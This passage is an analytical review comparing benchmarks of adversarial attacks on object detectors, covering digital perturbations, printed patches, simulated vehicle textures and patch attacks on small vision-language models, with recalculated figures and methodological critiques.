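| Chow and colleagues, 2020 | TOG, DAG, R-AP, UEA | Six models from the YOLOv3, SSD and Faster R-CNN families | VOC2007 test set; COCO for one YOLOv3 | Each attack's own settings |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2024 | TOG, CAA, EBAD, DPatch, DPAttack | Two for all attacks; many more for EBAD | COCO 2017 validation set | Ten queries; 10 levels out of 255, except for patches |
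| DetecBench, 2025 | FGSM, BIM, PGD | 61 | Mostly COCO | 8 levels out of 255; 20 steps for BIM and PGD |
| Winter and colleagues, 2026 | OSFD, EBAD, CAA, PhantomSponges | Seven | VOC2007 test set | Default settings, plus other values of ε for EBAD and CAA |

DetecBench, from *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), compares detectors rather than attacks. It uses three general-purpose white-box attacks. FGSM changes the image in one step, BIM takes many small steps, and PGD does the same from a random starting point. The untargeted version of TOG works in nearly the same way as BIM, so running BIM on DetecBench's 61 detectors is close to running untargeted TOG on them.

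### Which attacks come first?

In the oldest benchmark, the ranking of attacks depends on whether the attacker has access to the target detector. Chow and colleagues used all four attacks to generate adversarial images against Faster R-CNN, then tested the same images on other detectors. The table gives relative mAP drops calculated from their scores.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN (%) | YOLOv3 (%) | SSD300 (%) | Largest pixel change (out of 255) |
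|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | 96.1 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 8 |
| DAG | 94.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 6 |
| R-AP | 92.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 21 |
| UEA | 73.2 | 37.8 | 38.1 | 87 |

UEA ranks last on Faster R-CNN and far ahead on the other two detectors. Its large pixel changes probably explain much of its success on those two, as the team suggests. Its poor result on Faster R-CNN is mostly due to image size. UEA produces images of 300 by 300 pixels, which the main test enlarged to 600 by 600. When Faster R-CNN ran at 300 by 300, UEA reduced the detector's mAP by 94 per cent, about as much as DAG did in the main test.

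Nguyen and colleagues also found that TOG was the strongest attack when the attacker has full access. Some of their printed percentages don't match the mAP scores beside them, as with the two TOG figures corrected earlier. One of these errors, for DPAttack, also changes the ranking on YOLOv3.

| Attack on YOLOv3, ten queries | Attacked mAP (%) | Printed drop (%) | Recalculated drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
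| None | 52.8 | – | – |
| TOG, untargeted | 21.7 | 60.22 | 58.9 |
| TOG, vanishing | 32.1 | 39.20 | 39.2 |
| TOG, fabrication | 38.3 | 27.46 | 27.5 |
| EBAD, one surrogate | 41.2 | 21.97 | 22.0 |
| EBAD, two surrogates | 42.4 | 19.70 | 19.7 |
| CAA | 44.3 | 16.09 | 16.1 |
| DPAttack | 45.0 | 22.68 | 14.8 |
| DPatch | 50.7 | 3.97 | 4.0 |

DPAttack does more damage than EBAD according to the printed figures, but less than CAA according to the recalculated ones. Its times and PSNR values are identical for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, which suggests the team tested one set of images on both detectors or copied some values from one table to the other.

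In Winter and colleagues' benchmark, OSFD ranks first on every detector that CAA and EBAD had no access to. On YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, which CAA uses as surrogates, CAA at ε = 30 does about as much damage as OSFD. PhantomSponges usually ranks last, but it removed 19.1 per cent of YOLOX's mAP, compared with 12.1 per cent for EBAD and 10.6 per cent for CAA at ε = 30. The PhantomSponges pattern came from YOLOv3, an older model in the same family as YOLOX.

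The team concludes that EBAD transfers better than CAA, but the evidence is weak. With both at ε = 30, EBAD does better on three of the five detectors that neither attack used, by at most 1.5 points, while CAA does better on the other two, by at most 2.2 points. EBAD's changes are also more visible at this setting, with an LPIPS of 0.40 against 0.31 for CAA.

### The same attack in two benchmarks

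EBAD and CAA are the only attacks in both of the last two comparisons. The table shows their relative mAP drops at a nominal ε of 10, with YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates in every case.

| Attack and target | Nguyen and colleagues (%) | Winter and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EBAD on YOLOv3 | 19.7 | 71.0 |
| EBAD on Faster R-CNN | 22.5 | 63.6 |
| CAA on YOLOv3 | 16.1 | 83.8 |
| CAA on Faster R-CNN | 16.7 | 89.0 |

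The number of surrogates doesn't explain the gap, because EBAD's drop in the first column would be 22.0 per cent with only YOLOv3 as a surrogate. The overlap threshold doesn't explain it either, because both teams calculated these scores at an IoU of 0.5. Several other differences might explain it.

| Difference | Nguyen and colleagues | Winter and colleagues | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects per image | About 7 (COCO) | About 2.4 (VOC) | Not for these attacks |
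| Training and test images | Both from COCO | Training on COCO, test on VOC | Partly |
| Meaning of ε in CAA | Limit on the total change | Size of each step | No |
| Number of attempts | Ten queries | Each attack's default | Partly |
| Model weights and code | MMDetection 3.3.0 | MMDetection, version not stated | Only for TOG |

The number of objects per image could explain much of the gap for EBAD, which tries to mislabel one object in each image. If it always succeeds, it mislabels about 41 per cent of the objects in VOC and 14 per cent of those in COCO. The ratio is about three, which is close to the factors of 3.6 and 2.8 by which EBAD's measured drops differ. The calculation is rough, because mAP gives rare classes extra weight and each wrong label also adds a false detection. But it suggests that EBAD could be equally successful in both benchmarks.

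CAA's drops differ between the two benchmarks by a factor of more than five. The most likely further explanation is that Winter and colleagues' version uses a looser meaning of ε, which let some pixel values change by far more than 10 levels. This would also explain why CAA beats EBAD in one benchmark and loses to it in the other.

The further training on clean VOC images, described earlier, partly tested the effect of the mismatch between training and test images. It cut YOLOv3's drop to 36 per cent under EBAD and 63 per cent under CAA. Even if the whole improvement came from removing the mismatch, both drops are still well above those on COCO.

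More queries help CAA but not EBAD. Going from one query to ten raised the drop CAA caused on YOLOv3 from 8.9 to 16.1 per cent, while the drop from EBAD with two surrogates stayed at 19.7 per cent. CAA might improve further with more queries, though ten is already more than the two to six its designers used.

TOG allows a similar comparison between the two older benchmarks, and the dataset matters much less for this attack. In Chow and colleagues' tests, untargeted TOG removed 99.3 per cent of YOLOv3's mAP on VOC and 93.5 per cent on COCO. This is to be expected of an attack on every object at once. Yet Nguyen and colleagues' rewritten TOG removed only 58.9 per cent on COCO, with the same ten steps and a slightly higher pixel limit. The difference must therefore come from the code, the step size, the model weights or the input size.

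Researchers could settle most of the disagreement about EBAD and CAA by running the same code on COCO and VOC, with the same limit on the final image, and recording how often the chosen object receives the chosen label. If that rate is similar on both datasets while the mAP drops differ, the number of objects per image is the main cause of the difference.

### Do attacks fail to transfer to transformers?

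Winter and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. The table gives relative mAP drops in per cent, with an asterisk where the attack had access to the target's weights.

| Target and backbone | Where it uses a transformer | EBAD, ε = 30, aimed at YOLOv3 | OSFD, built on YOLOv3 | OSFD, built on Faster R-CNN | OSFD, built on Mask R-CNN |
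|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | Nowhere | 74.5* | 91.3* | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Nowhere | 72.5* | 90.7 | 95.7* | 89.8 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | Nowhere | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| YOLOX, CSPNet | Nowhere | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | After the backbone | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | Backbone | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4* |
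| DINO, Swin-L | Both | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

OSFD sharply reduces the accuracy of two of the three detectors that contain transformers. DETR loses about as much as the convolutional detectors, and Mask R-CNN, whose Swin-T backbone is a transformer, loses more than YOLOX in both OSFD tests where the attacker lacked its weights. EBAD also reduces DETR's accuracy more than FCOS's, although both use a ResNet-50 backbone. Nguyen and colleagues found the same order for EBAD at ε = 10, with drops of 16.6 per cent for DETR and 11.8 per cent for FCOS.

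Only DINO stands out for its resistance. Its Swin-L backbone has about seven times as many parameters as Swin-T and is usually pretrained on about 14 million images, compared with 1.3 million for Swin-T. DINO is also a newer design and has the highest clean score of the seven detectors. Any of these differences could explain its resistance, and results from one model aren't enough to tell which. MMDetection also offers DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone, so testing that version would be an easy way to measure how much the backbone matters.

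An attack's measured effect also depends on the surrogate. Winter and colleagues write that DINO loses at most 27.3 per cent under OSFD, but their results table shows a drop of 40.2 per cent when they built the attack on Mask R-CNN with a smaller Swin backbone than DINO's. None of the attacks used DINO or any other detector with a large transformer backbone as a surrogate, so the benchmark doesn't show how well an attack designed for such models would transfer.

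The choice of surrogate also had a large effect in the 2020 benchmark. TOG images built on SSD512 cut Faster R-CNN's mAP by 47 per cent, but those built on Faster R-CNN cut SSD512's by only 2 per cent. Both detectors use the same VGG16 backbone, so a shared backbone doesn't guarantee that an attack transfers.

Attacks can succeed against DINO when the attacker has its weights. Yahn and colleagues ran AFOG on DINO with several backbones, using COCO images. The table compares three of those backbones.

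| Backbone | Type | Parameters in the whole detector (millions) | Clean mAP (%) | mAP under AFOG (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 48 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 89.2 |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 219 | 55.4 | 3.9 | 93.0 |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 217 | 56.8 | 7.3 | 87.1 |

DINO loses most of its score under attack whether its backbone is Swin-L, ConvNeXt or ResNet-50. The Swin-L version does slightly better than the ConvNeXt version, which has a convolutional backbone of the same size. More parameters don't clearly help, since the ResNet-50 version also does better than the ConvNeXt version, which has more than four times as many.

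DetecBench's results for white-box attacks are similar. Across its 61 detectors, transformer backbones were only slightly more robust than convolutional ones, and the number of parameters had a moderate effect on robustness. DINO, GLIP (which also learns from text) and RTMDet (a recent one-stage detector) did comparatively well, but only with large backbones. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found almost no relation between a detector's clean mAP and its mAP under BIM and PGD. However, detectors with higher clean mAP were more robust to blur, fog and other ordinary image faults.

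A detector can resist transferred attacks without being robust. Nguyen and colleagues tested seven detectors, using each in turn as EBAD's only surrogate to attack all seven. A small YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone lost 43.4 per cent of its mAP when it was its own surrogate, the most of any detector. It lost an average of only 4.4 per cent when the other six were the surrogates, the least of any detector.

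### How much damage would random noise do?

Any change to an image can hurt detection slightly, so a small drop in accuracy on a detector the attack wasn't built on may have little to do with the attack's design. A fair test therefore also needs random changes of similar strength. Of the four benchmarks, only the one by Nguyen and colleagues reports such a control at the attack's own pixel limit. They tested noise that changed pixel values by at most 10 levels alongside EBAD images, which they built on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 while querying a third detector, RetinaNet.

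The paper describes this as a test on 26 unseen detectors, but its table lists 23, including the two surrogates and RetinaNet. The seven below were all unseen.

| Target | Noise: relative mAP drop (%) | EBAD: relative mAP drop (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.54 | 16.61 | 11.07 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.32 | 15.14 | 9.82 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 2.41 | 7.03 | 4.62 |
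| GLIP, Swin-T | 3.26 | 7.07 | 3.81 |
| RTMDet-L | 3.78 | 7.41 | 3.63 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 2.91 | 5.82 | 2.91 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.45 | 4.12 | 1.67 |

Noise alone does about 60 per cent as much damage as EBAD to Grounding DINO with the Swin-B backbone, and about a third as much as EBAD to DETR. Recent detectors tend to lose less under both noise and EBAD, so part of their advantage is probably a general tolerance of degraded images. RTMDet-L, which is convolutional, and the old, small MobileNet version of YOLOv3 both do about as well as GLIP with a transformer backbone, so a low drop here doesn't seem to require a transformer or a large model.

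The differences in the last column are only a rough estimate of what the attack adds, because the effects of noise and of a deliberate perturbation aren't additive. The paper also doesn't describe how the team drew the noise. If the values were spread evenly between −10 and 10, the RMS change would be 5.8 levels, slightly less than the 6.6 that EBAD's PSNR implies in the main Faster R-CNN test. If every value moved by 10, the RMS change would be 10 levels, more than the attack's.

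These drops are also small because EBAD is designed to make the detector mislabel only one of the seven or so objects in a typical COCO image. EBAD removed only 8.0 per cent of DETR's mAP even when DETR was its own surrogate, whereas AFOG removed 90 per cent from a DETR with the same backbone. The low figure is therefore better evidence about EBAD, or about mAP as a measure of it, than about DETR's robustness.

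Random noise of the same strength might account for some of the small drops in Winter and colleagues' benchmark, such as the 4.5 and 3.8 per cent that EBAD and CAA at ε = 30 took off DINO's mAP. Noise can't plausibly explain OSFD's drops of 15 to 40 per cent. OSFD changes no pixel by more than 7 levels, and in Nguyen and colleagues' test, noise of up to 10 levels lowered no detector's score by more than 6 per cent.

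EBAD's results on recent detectors also depended on the surrogates. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced Faster R-CNN with GLIP as one of the two surrogates, the drop on Grounding DINO with Swin-T rose from 5.82 to 7.95 per cent, while the drop on DETR fell from 16.61 to 12.50 per cent. GLIP and this Grounding DINO both have Swin-T backbones and learn from text. Four older surrogates produced larger drops than either pair, 9.14 per cent on Grounding DINO and 25.47 per cent on DETR. A varied set of surrogates seems to help most, but a surrogate closely related to the target can help when the attacker can use only two.

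### What the selections leave out

No attack appears in all four benchmarks, so nobody can merge their rankings. Winter and colleagues' benchmark also has no vanishing attack, because no code was available, and omits TOG and AFOG. OSFD therefore ranks first there among only four attacks.

Nguyen and colleagues tested TOG and two patch attacks, but used rewritten versions of TOG and DPatch. TOG still led by a large margin. DPatch came last, but that result is less informative because of the ten-query limit. TOG's designers ran the 2020 benchmark and knew their own attack best, which may have contributed to its narrow win on Faster R-CNN.

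The default settings that Winter and colleagues use don't put attacks on equal terms either, because ε limits different quantities in different attacks. Defaults show what an attack does when run as its designers intended, which is useful to someone who wants to download and run it. But they can't show which attack would do the most damage with the same visibility and computing time.

DetecBench avoids the problem of unequal settings by giving BIM and PGD the same pixel limit and number of steps on every detector. The team acknowledges that the benchmark may miss weaknesses specific to detection, such as those in NMS, and plans to add attacks designed for detectors.

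### The choice of attack also changes which defence looks best

Adversarial training adds attacked images to a detector's training data so that the detector learns to handle them. Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 further on attacked VOC images, using a different attack or mixture of attacks each time, and tested every version against the same attacks. The table gives mAP in per cent.

| Training images | Clean test | OSFD, built on YOLOv3 | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 | PhantomSponges |
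|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.8 | 8.3 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 63.9 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 27.3 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 73.0 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 64.7 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 | 53.0 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 66.8 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 65.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD at ε = 50 | 73.0 | 68.9 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 67.4 |

A team that tested with only OSFD or only EBAD would choose to train on that same attack. Training on the mixture comes close to the best result in both tests, and the pattern was similar for Faster R-CNN. But these scores probably overstate the protection against an attacker who knows the new weights. The version trained on EBAD scored 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 on images attacked with EBAD at ε = 10, and the version trained on OSFD also scored slightly higher under CAA at ε = 10 than on clean images. An attack fitted to the new weights should not improve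 detection, so the tests most likely reused images made for the original detector. To measure the defence properly, researchers would have to run each attack again on each trained detector.

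## Can patches and physical attacks be compared on the same terms?

Winter and colleagues limit their benchmark to digital attacks that don't use patches. This may be because they measure changes to an image with L2 and LPIPS, which suit attacks meant to go unseen. Most patches are visible by design, though some attacks, such as RPAttack, alter only a few pixels of an object. For an ordinary patch, the relevant measures are its size, its position and how odd it looks. A printed patch also has to keep working as the light, viewing angle and distance change.

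In 2020, Chow and colleagues compared digital attacks with physical patches only by which detectors each applied to. Later benchmarks compare patches with one another under fixed conditions, but those conditions differ between benchmarks.

### What does a patch cost?

The measured effect of DPatch depends heavily on the test conditions. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists the published result, in which a patch of 40 by 40 pixels cut mAP on VOC2007 from 65.7 per cent to zero. Nguyen and colleagues measured a drop of only 6 per cent, probably largely because their training was shorter, but they also found that the patch's success depends on its position in the image.

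Size has no standard unit. A 40-pixel square covers 0.85 per cent of a 500×375 photograph but less of a larger one. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM Era*, instead scale the patch to the person wearing it:

side of patch = 0.5 × the shorter side of the person's box

The patch covers 8 per cent of the box on a standing person whose box is 60 pixels wide and 180 tall, but 25 per cent on a seated person with a square box. For printed patches, the share of the object is still a better measure than the share of the image, because when someone walks from 3 metres to 9 metres away, the person and the patch both shrink to a ninth of their original area in the image.

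Making a patch look natural can also weaken the attack. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested patches on pictures of people. With three conspicuous patches, the average precision for people was between 34 and 44 per cent. It was 73 per cent with GNAP and 71 per cent with DM-NAP, two patches that image generators had made to look natural. The natural-looking patches therefore did far less damage, but without ratings from viewers we can't tell how much less noticeable they were.

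Printing adds two more costs, which Liang and colleagues include as penalties when they train a patch:

- **Non-printability:** the average squared distance between each pixel's colour and the nearest colour a printer can produce.
- **Total variation:** the average difference between neighbouring pixels, which is high for fine detail that a camera may blur.

Papers could report both figures for the finished patch. But low values only make it more likely that a patch will survive printing.

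### Fixing the weather, angle and distance

Researchers who test attacks outdoors can't give every attack the same shadows and camera angle. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using CARLA, a driving simulator. It covers 23 attacks on vehicles, people and traffic signs, and 48 detectors. The main tests use 7,200 images per attack, one for each combination of three objects, ten weather conditions, two camera heights, eight directions, five distances and three locations. Each attacked image has a clean counterpart with the same scene and camera position.

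Their attack success rate is a relative drop, usually in recall rather than mAP. The strongest vehicle attack, ACTIVE, exceeds 70 per cent on some detectors, while most attacks on people stay below 20 per cent. Ten of the attacks on people have median rates between 0 and 7 per cent across the 48 detectors. Some results are negative, meaning the detector found people more easily with the pattern than without it.

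Lian and colleagues suggest that vehicle attacks do better because their designers accounted for the object's three-dimensional shape, whereas most attacks on people are flat patches. But the benchmark doesn't control for how much of the object is covered, which also affects the results. A clothing pattern called AdvTexture lowered the CornerNet detector's score from 87 to 81 when it covered part of the person, and to 74 when it covered the whole surface.

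In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) keep the object the same. They put three published vehicle textures, CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA, unchanged on the same simulated Audi. They had to match how the car's surface unfolds into a flat image, or the patterns would have been scrambled. They added a random texture and one of their own, then ran DETR on the results. The table averages the textures' scores over nine weather and lighting conditions from one fixed camera, and over four other camera paths at midday in clear weather.

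| Texture | Detector used to build it | Mean mAP, nine conditions (%) | Mean mAP, four other camera paths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | – | 100 | 96 |
| Random | – | 42 | 81 |
| CAMOU | Mask R-CNN | 49 | 86 |
| FCA | YOLOv3 | 24 | 74 |
| RAUCA | YOLOv3 | 0 | 46 |
| ALLUDE | DETR | 0 | 71 |

Phute and colleagues built the ALLUDE texture with full access to DETR and for the same fixed camera they used in the weather test. RAUCA had neither advantage, but it matched ALLUDE in the weather test and did more damage on the other camera paths.

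The weather averages also hide results that are nearly all or nothing. FCA left DETR with an mAP of 100 per cent at midday and zero at dusk. A fixed camera records almost the same picture of a parked car each time, so the detector tends to find the car in all the frames or none.

In a separate experiment, Phute and colleagues optimised new textures for ten kinds of object. They sampled 100 of 5,400 combinations of object, camera path, weather, attack method and detector, and left out 14 in which the detector missed the object even without an attack. The attack suppressed detection of traffic lights in all eight tests, pedestrians in one of ten and fire hydrants in none of ten. Every texture had an ε of 128, but this didn't allow the same change in every image, because textures wrap around objects differently and only the pedestrian's clothes could change. A texture's ε therefore can't be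 compared between objects, let alone with an ε for a whole image.

### How much damage does any pattern do?

A car covered in random colours can be hard to detect simply because it looks unlike the cars in the detector's training images. Lian and colleagues also tested a random texture, but they calculated each attack's success rate relative to the clean car, not the randomly textured one. The table gives mAP in their vehicle tests, with the relative drop in brackets.

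| Detector | Clean (%) | Random texture (%) | ACTIVE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77.2 | 37.5 (−51) | 14.1 (−82) |
| DETR | 63.6 | 11.4 (−82) | 4.8 (−92) |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 78.0 | 35.1 (−55) | 23.6 (−70) |
| YOLOv8 | 92.9 | 79.1 (−15) | 76.1 (−18) |

On DETR and YOLOv8, the random texture caused most of the damage that ACTIVE did. On Faster R-CNN, four of the eight vehicle attacks caused less damage than the random texture. CAMOU also caused less damage than random colours in both of Phute and colleagues' averages. A success rate measured against clean images therefore includes damage that random textures or colours would also cause.

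Liang and colleagues build a control into their measure, the conditional attack success rate (cASR). They first cover part of the person with a plain grey square the same size as the patch, and keep only the images in which the model still finds the person. The cASR is the share of those images in which the adversarial patch makes the model fail.

Suppose a model misses the person in 20 of 100 images with the grey square, and in the same 20 plus 40 more with the adversarial patch. The ordinary success rate is 60 per cent, which includes failures that any covering would cause. Subtracting the grey result gives 40 per cent, which is too low because the patch had no chance to cause a new failure in the first 20 images. The cASR leaves those 20 out and divides the 40 new failures by the remaining 80 images, which gives 50 per cent. A grey square is a mild control, though, and the vehicle results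 suggest that a random pattern would account for more of the failures.

### Comparing detectors with vision-language models

Liang and colleagues developed cASR to compare detectors with vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction and can return the coordinates of a box. They trained a separate patch for each of six detectors and five small vision-language models, with full access to each model. They tested the patches on 331 photographs similar to the training images and 999 street scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, each with exactly one person.

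To make the outputs comparable, every answer is converted to the same box format, and a malformed answer counts as no box. A model succeeds if it returns a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 with the person. Vision-language models give no confidence scores, so all their boxes count. A box from an ordinary detector counts only if its confidence is at least 0.5, and the threshold is 0.3 for detectors that search for objects named in a text prompt. The table shows six of the eleven models.

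| Model | Type | cASR (%) | Failures with no box (% of the same images) | cASR on Waymo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Detector | 78.3 | 72.8 | 86.1 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | Text-guided detector | 63.6 | 49.4 | 62.1 |
| YOLO-World | Text-guided detector | 18.2 | 15.6 | 25.3 |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language | 57.7 | 56.7 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language | 20.1 | 0.0 | 39.7 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language | 9.2 | 0.7 | 9.6 |

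The detectors' cASR ranges from 18.2 to 78.3 per cent and the vision-language models' from 9.2 to 57.7. This overlap supports Liang and colleagues' conclusion that vision-language models can be as vulnerable as detectors. The ranking of individual models is much less certain. Grounding DINO Tiny's cASR is 4.5 per cent at a confidence threshold of 0.1 and 81.2 per cent at 0.4. The cASR of MiniCPM-V, the most robust model in the table, rises from 9.2 to 42.7 per cent when the instruction is reworded, with no change to the patch.

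The attack also suits some models better than others. It makes a vision-language model less likely to write the token that opens a box. InternVL3 can't return a box without that token, but Qwen3-VL and MiniCPM-V write coordinates as ordinary text, so the attack can at most move the box. Their scores may be low partly because the attack doesn't suit them. A patch trained to push the coordinates away from the person would test these two models more fairly.

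Liang and colleagues also distinguish failures that produce no box from those that produce a box on the patch or somewhere else. They consider a missing box less dangerous because the rest of the system can detect it. This holds only if the system already has the information that someone is there, as in these test images. On a real road, no box usually means no pedestrian. The classification also depends on the overlap rule, since PASR would count a box on the patch as a detection of the person wearing it.

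### Scoring a defence against patches

Many defences look for the patch and cover it before the detector processes the image, and some papers judge these defences by how accurately they locate the patch. Zheng and colleagues tested whether that accuracy predicts how well a defence protects the detector. They used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, and applied them to photographs from INRIA and COCO to produce 94,000 images of 416 by 416 pixels. The table gives the average precision for detecting people under attacks meant to hide them, for four of the 11 defences they examined.

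| Defence | Mean AP (%) | Lowest AP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 |

NAPGuard locates patches most accurately, but attacks succeed least often against NutNet, whose accuracy is only average. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the attacked object's AP is a better guide to a defence's performance than patch-detection accuracy. I would expect this almost by definition, since the defence is meant to let the detector find the person again.

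The mean scores of NutNet and NAPGuard are also only 0.6 points apart. The results for individual attacks are clearer evidence. Against GNAP, the area NAPGuard marked overlapped the true patches by only 10.6 per cent, yet AP rose from 73.5 to 81.3. Covering part of a patch may be enough to disable it. Larger patches were easier to locate, but AP after the defence was lower, perhaps because covering a large patch also hides more of the person.

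### Do the results hold in real photographs?

| Benchmark | Held equal | Not held equal | Check with printed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues | Scene, weather, light and camera position | Covered area, and the model used to build each attack | None reported |
| Phute and colleagues, published textures | Car, detector, weather and camera paths | Access to the detector | None |
| Zheng and colleagues | Image size, patch placement and full access to the detector | Shape and appearance of the patches | 540 photographs of 30 patches |
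| Liang and colleagues | Patch position, scaling rule, training length and overlap rule | Confidence thresholds, input size and instructions | None; digital patches on real photographs |

Lian and colleagues show simulated pictures that are hard to tell from photographs, but a detector may still react differently to them. They also reproduced published results after removing bad weather, darkness and long distances. YOLOv7 scored 41 under the ACTIVE attack, against a reported 42. Phute and colleagues say that ACTIVE's designers also worked in CARLA, so this match probably shows that two simulations agree. A better check would be to print a few of the textures, photograph them on a real car and see whether the attacks rank in the same order.

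Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches at 3, 6 and 9 metres, in five levels of light and from different angles. AP rose from about 60 to 85 per cent with distance, so the patches worked best close up. Defences that had done well on digital patches generally did well on the printed ones too, but PAD fell behind many of the others because it often mistook people for patches. The test is small, with an average of 18 frames per patch, or just over one for each combination of distance and light, without accounting for the different angles.

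### Could one scale cover faint changes and patches?

Pixel-based measures can't provide a common scale, as DPatch's high PSNR showed. Perceptual distances have a further problem with physical attacks because they require a clean version of the same image for comparison. A camera that films someone in a patterned shirt never records the same scene without the pattern.

Dividing damage by the altered area seems fairer, but the result depends on how area is counted. TOG's attack on Faster R-CNN removed 96.1 per cent of mAP and changed 97.6 per cent of the pixels, a ratio of about 1. The same ratio for DPatch's published result on a 500×375 photograph is about 117. The order reverses if each change is also weighted by its squared size. Assuming that DPatch's pixels differ from the scene by 100 levels, its mean squared error is about 85, compared with 26 for TOG, so TOG does three times as much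 damage per unit of error. Both ratios also give high scores to tiny changes that do little harm, as does damage divided by LPIPS.

How noticeable an attack is to people is a more promising measure, because viewers can judge both kinds of image in one study. Studies usually ask whether an image has been altered, which doesn't suit patches. Everyone can see a colourful square on a T-shirt, but few people would think it was an attack. Asking whether a guard would step in comes closer to measuring the attacker's real risk, although the answer depends on the setting. The same square would attract more attention on a stop sign than on a shirt. If nobody watches the camera, neither a patch nor a faint change carries any risk by this measure.

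Damage is easier to put on a common scale than the limits on what an attacker can change. Researchers could report how much more damage each attack does than a harmless change of the same size, using random noise for whole-image attacks and a random pattern of equal area for patches. The limits would still need to be set separately for each situation. An attacker who can edit image files can choose between a patch and a faint perturbation, so it makes sense to compare the two, with viewers judging how noticeable each is in the saved files. An attacker who can only walk past the camera can't change every pixel, so the useful comparison is between printed patterns of the same size at the same distances.
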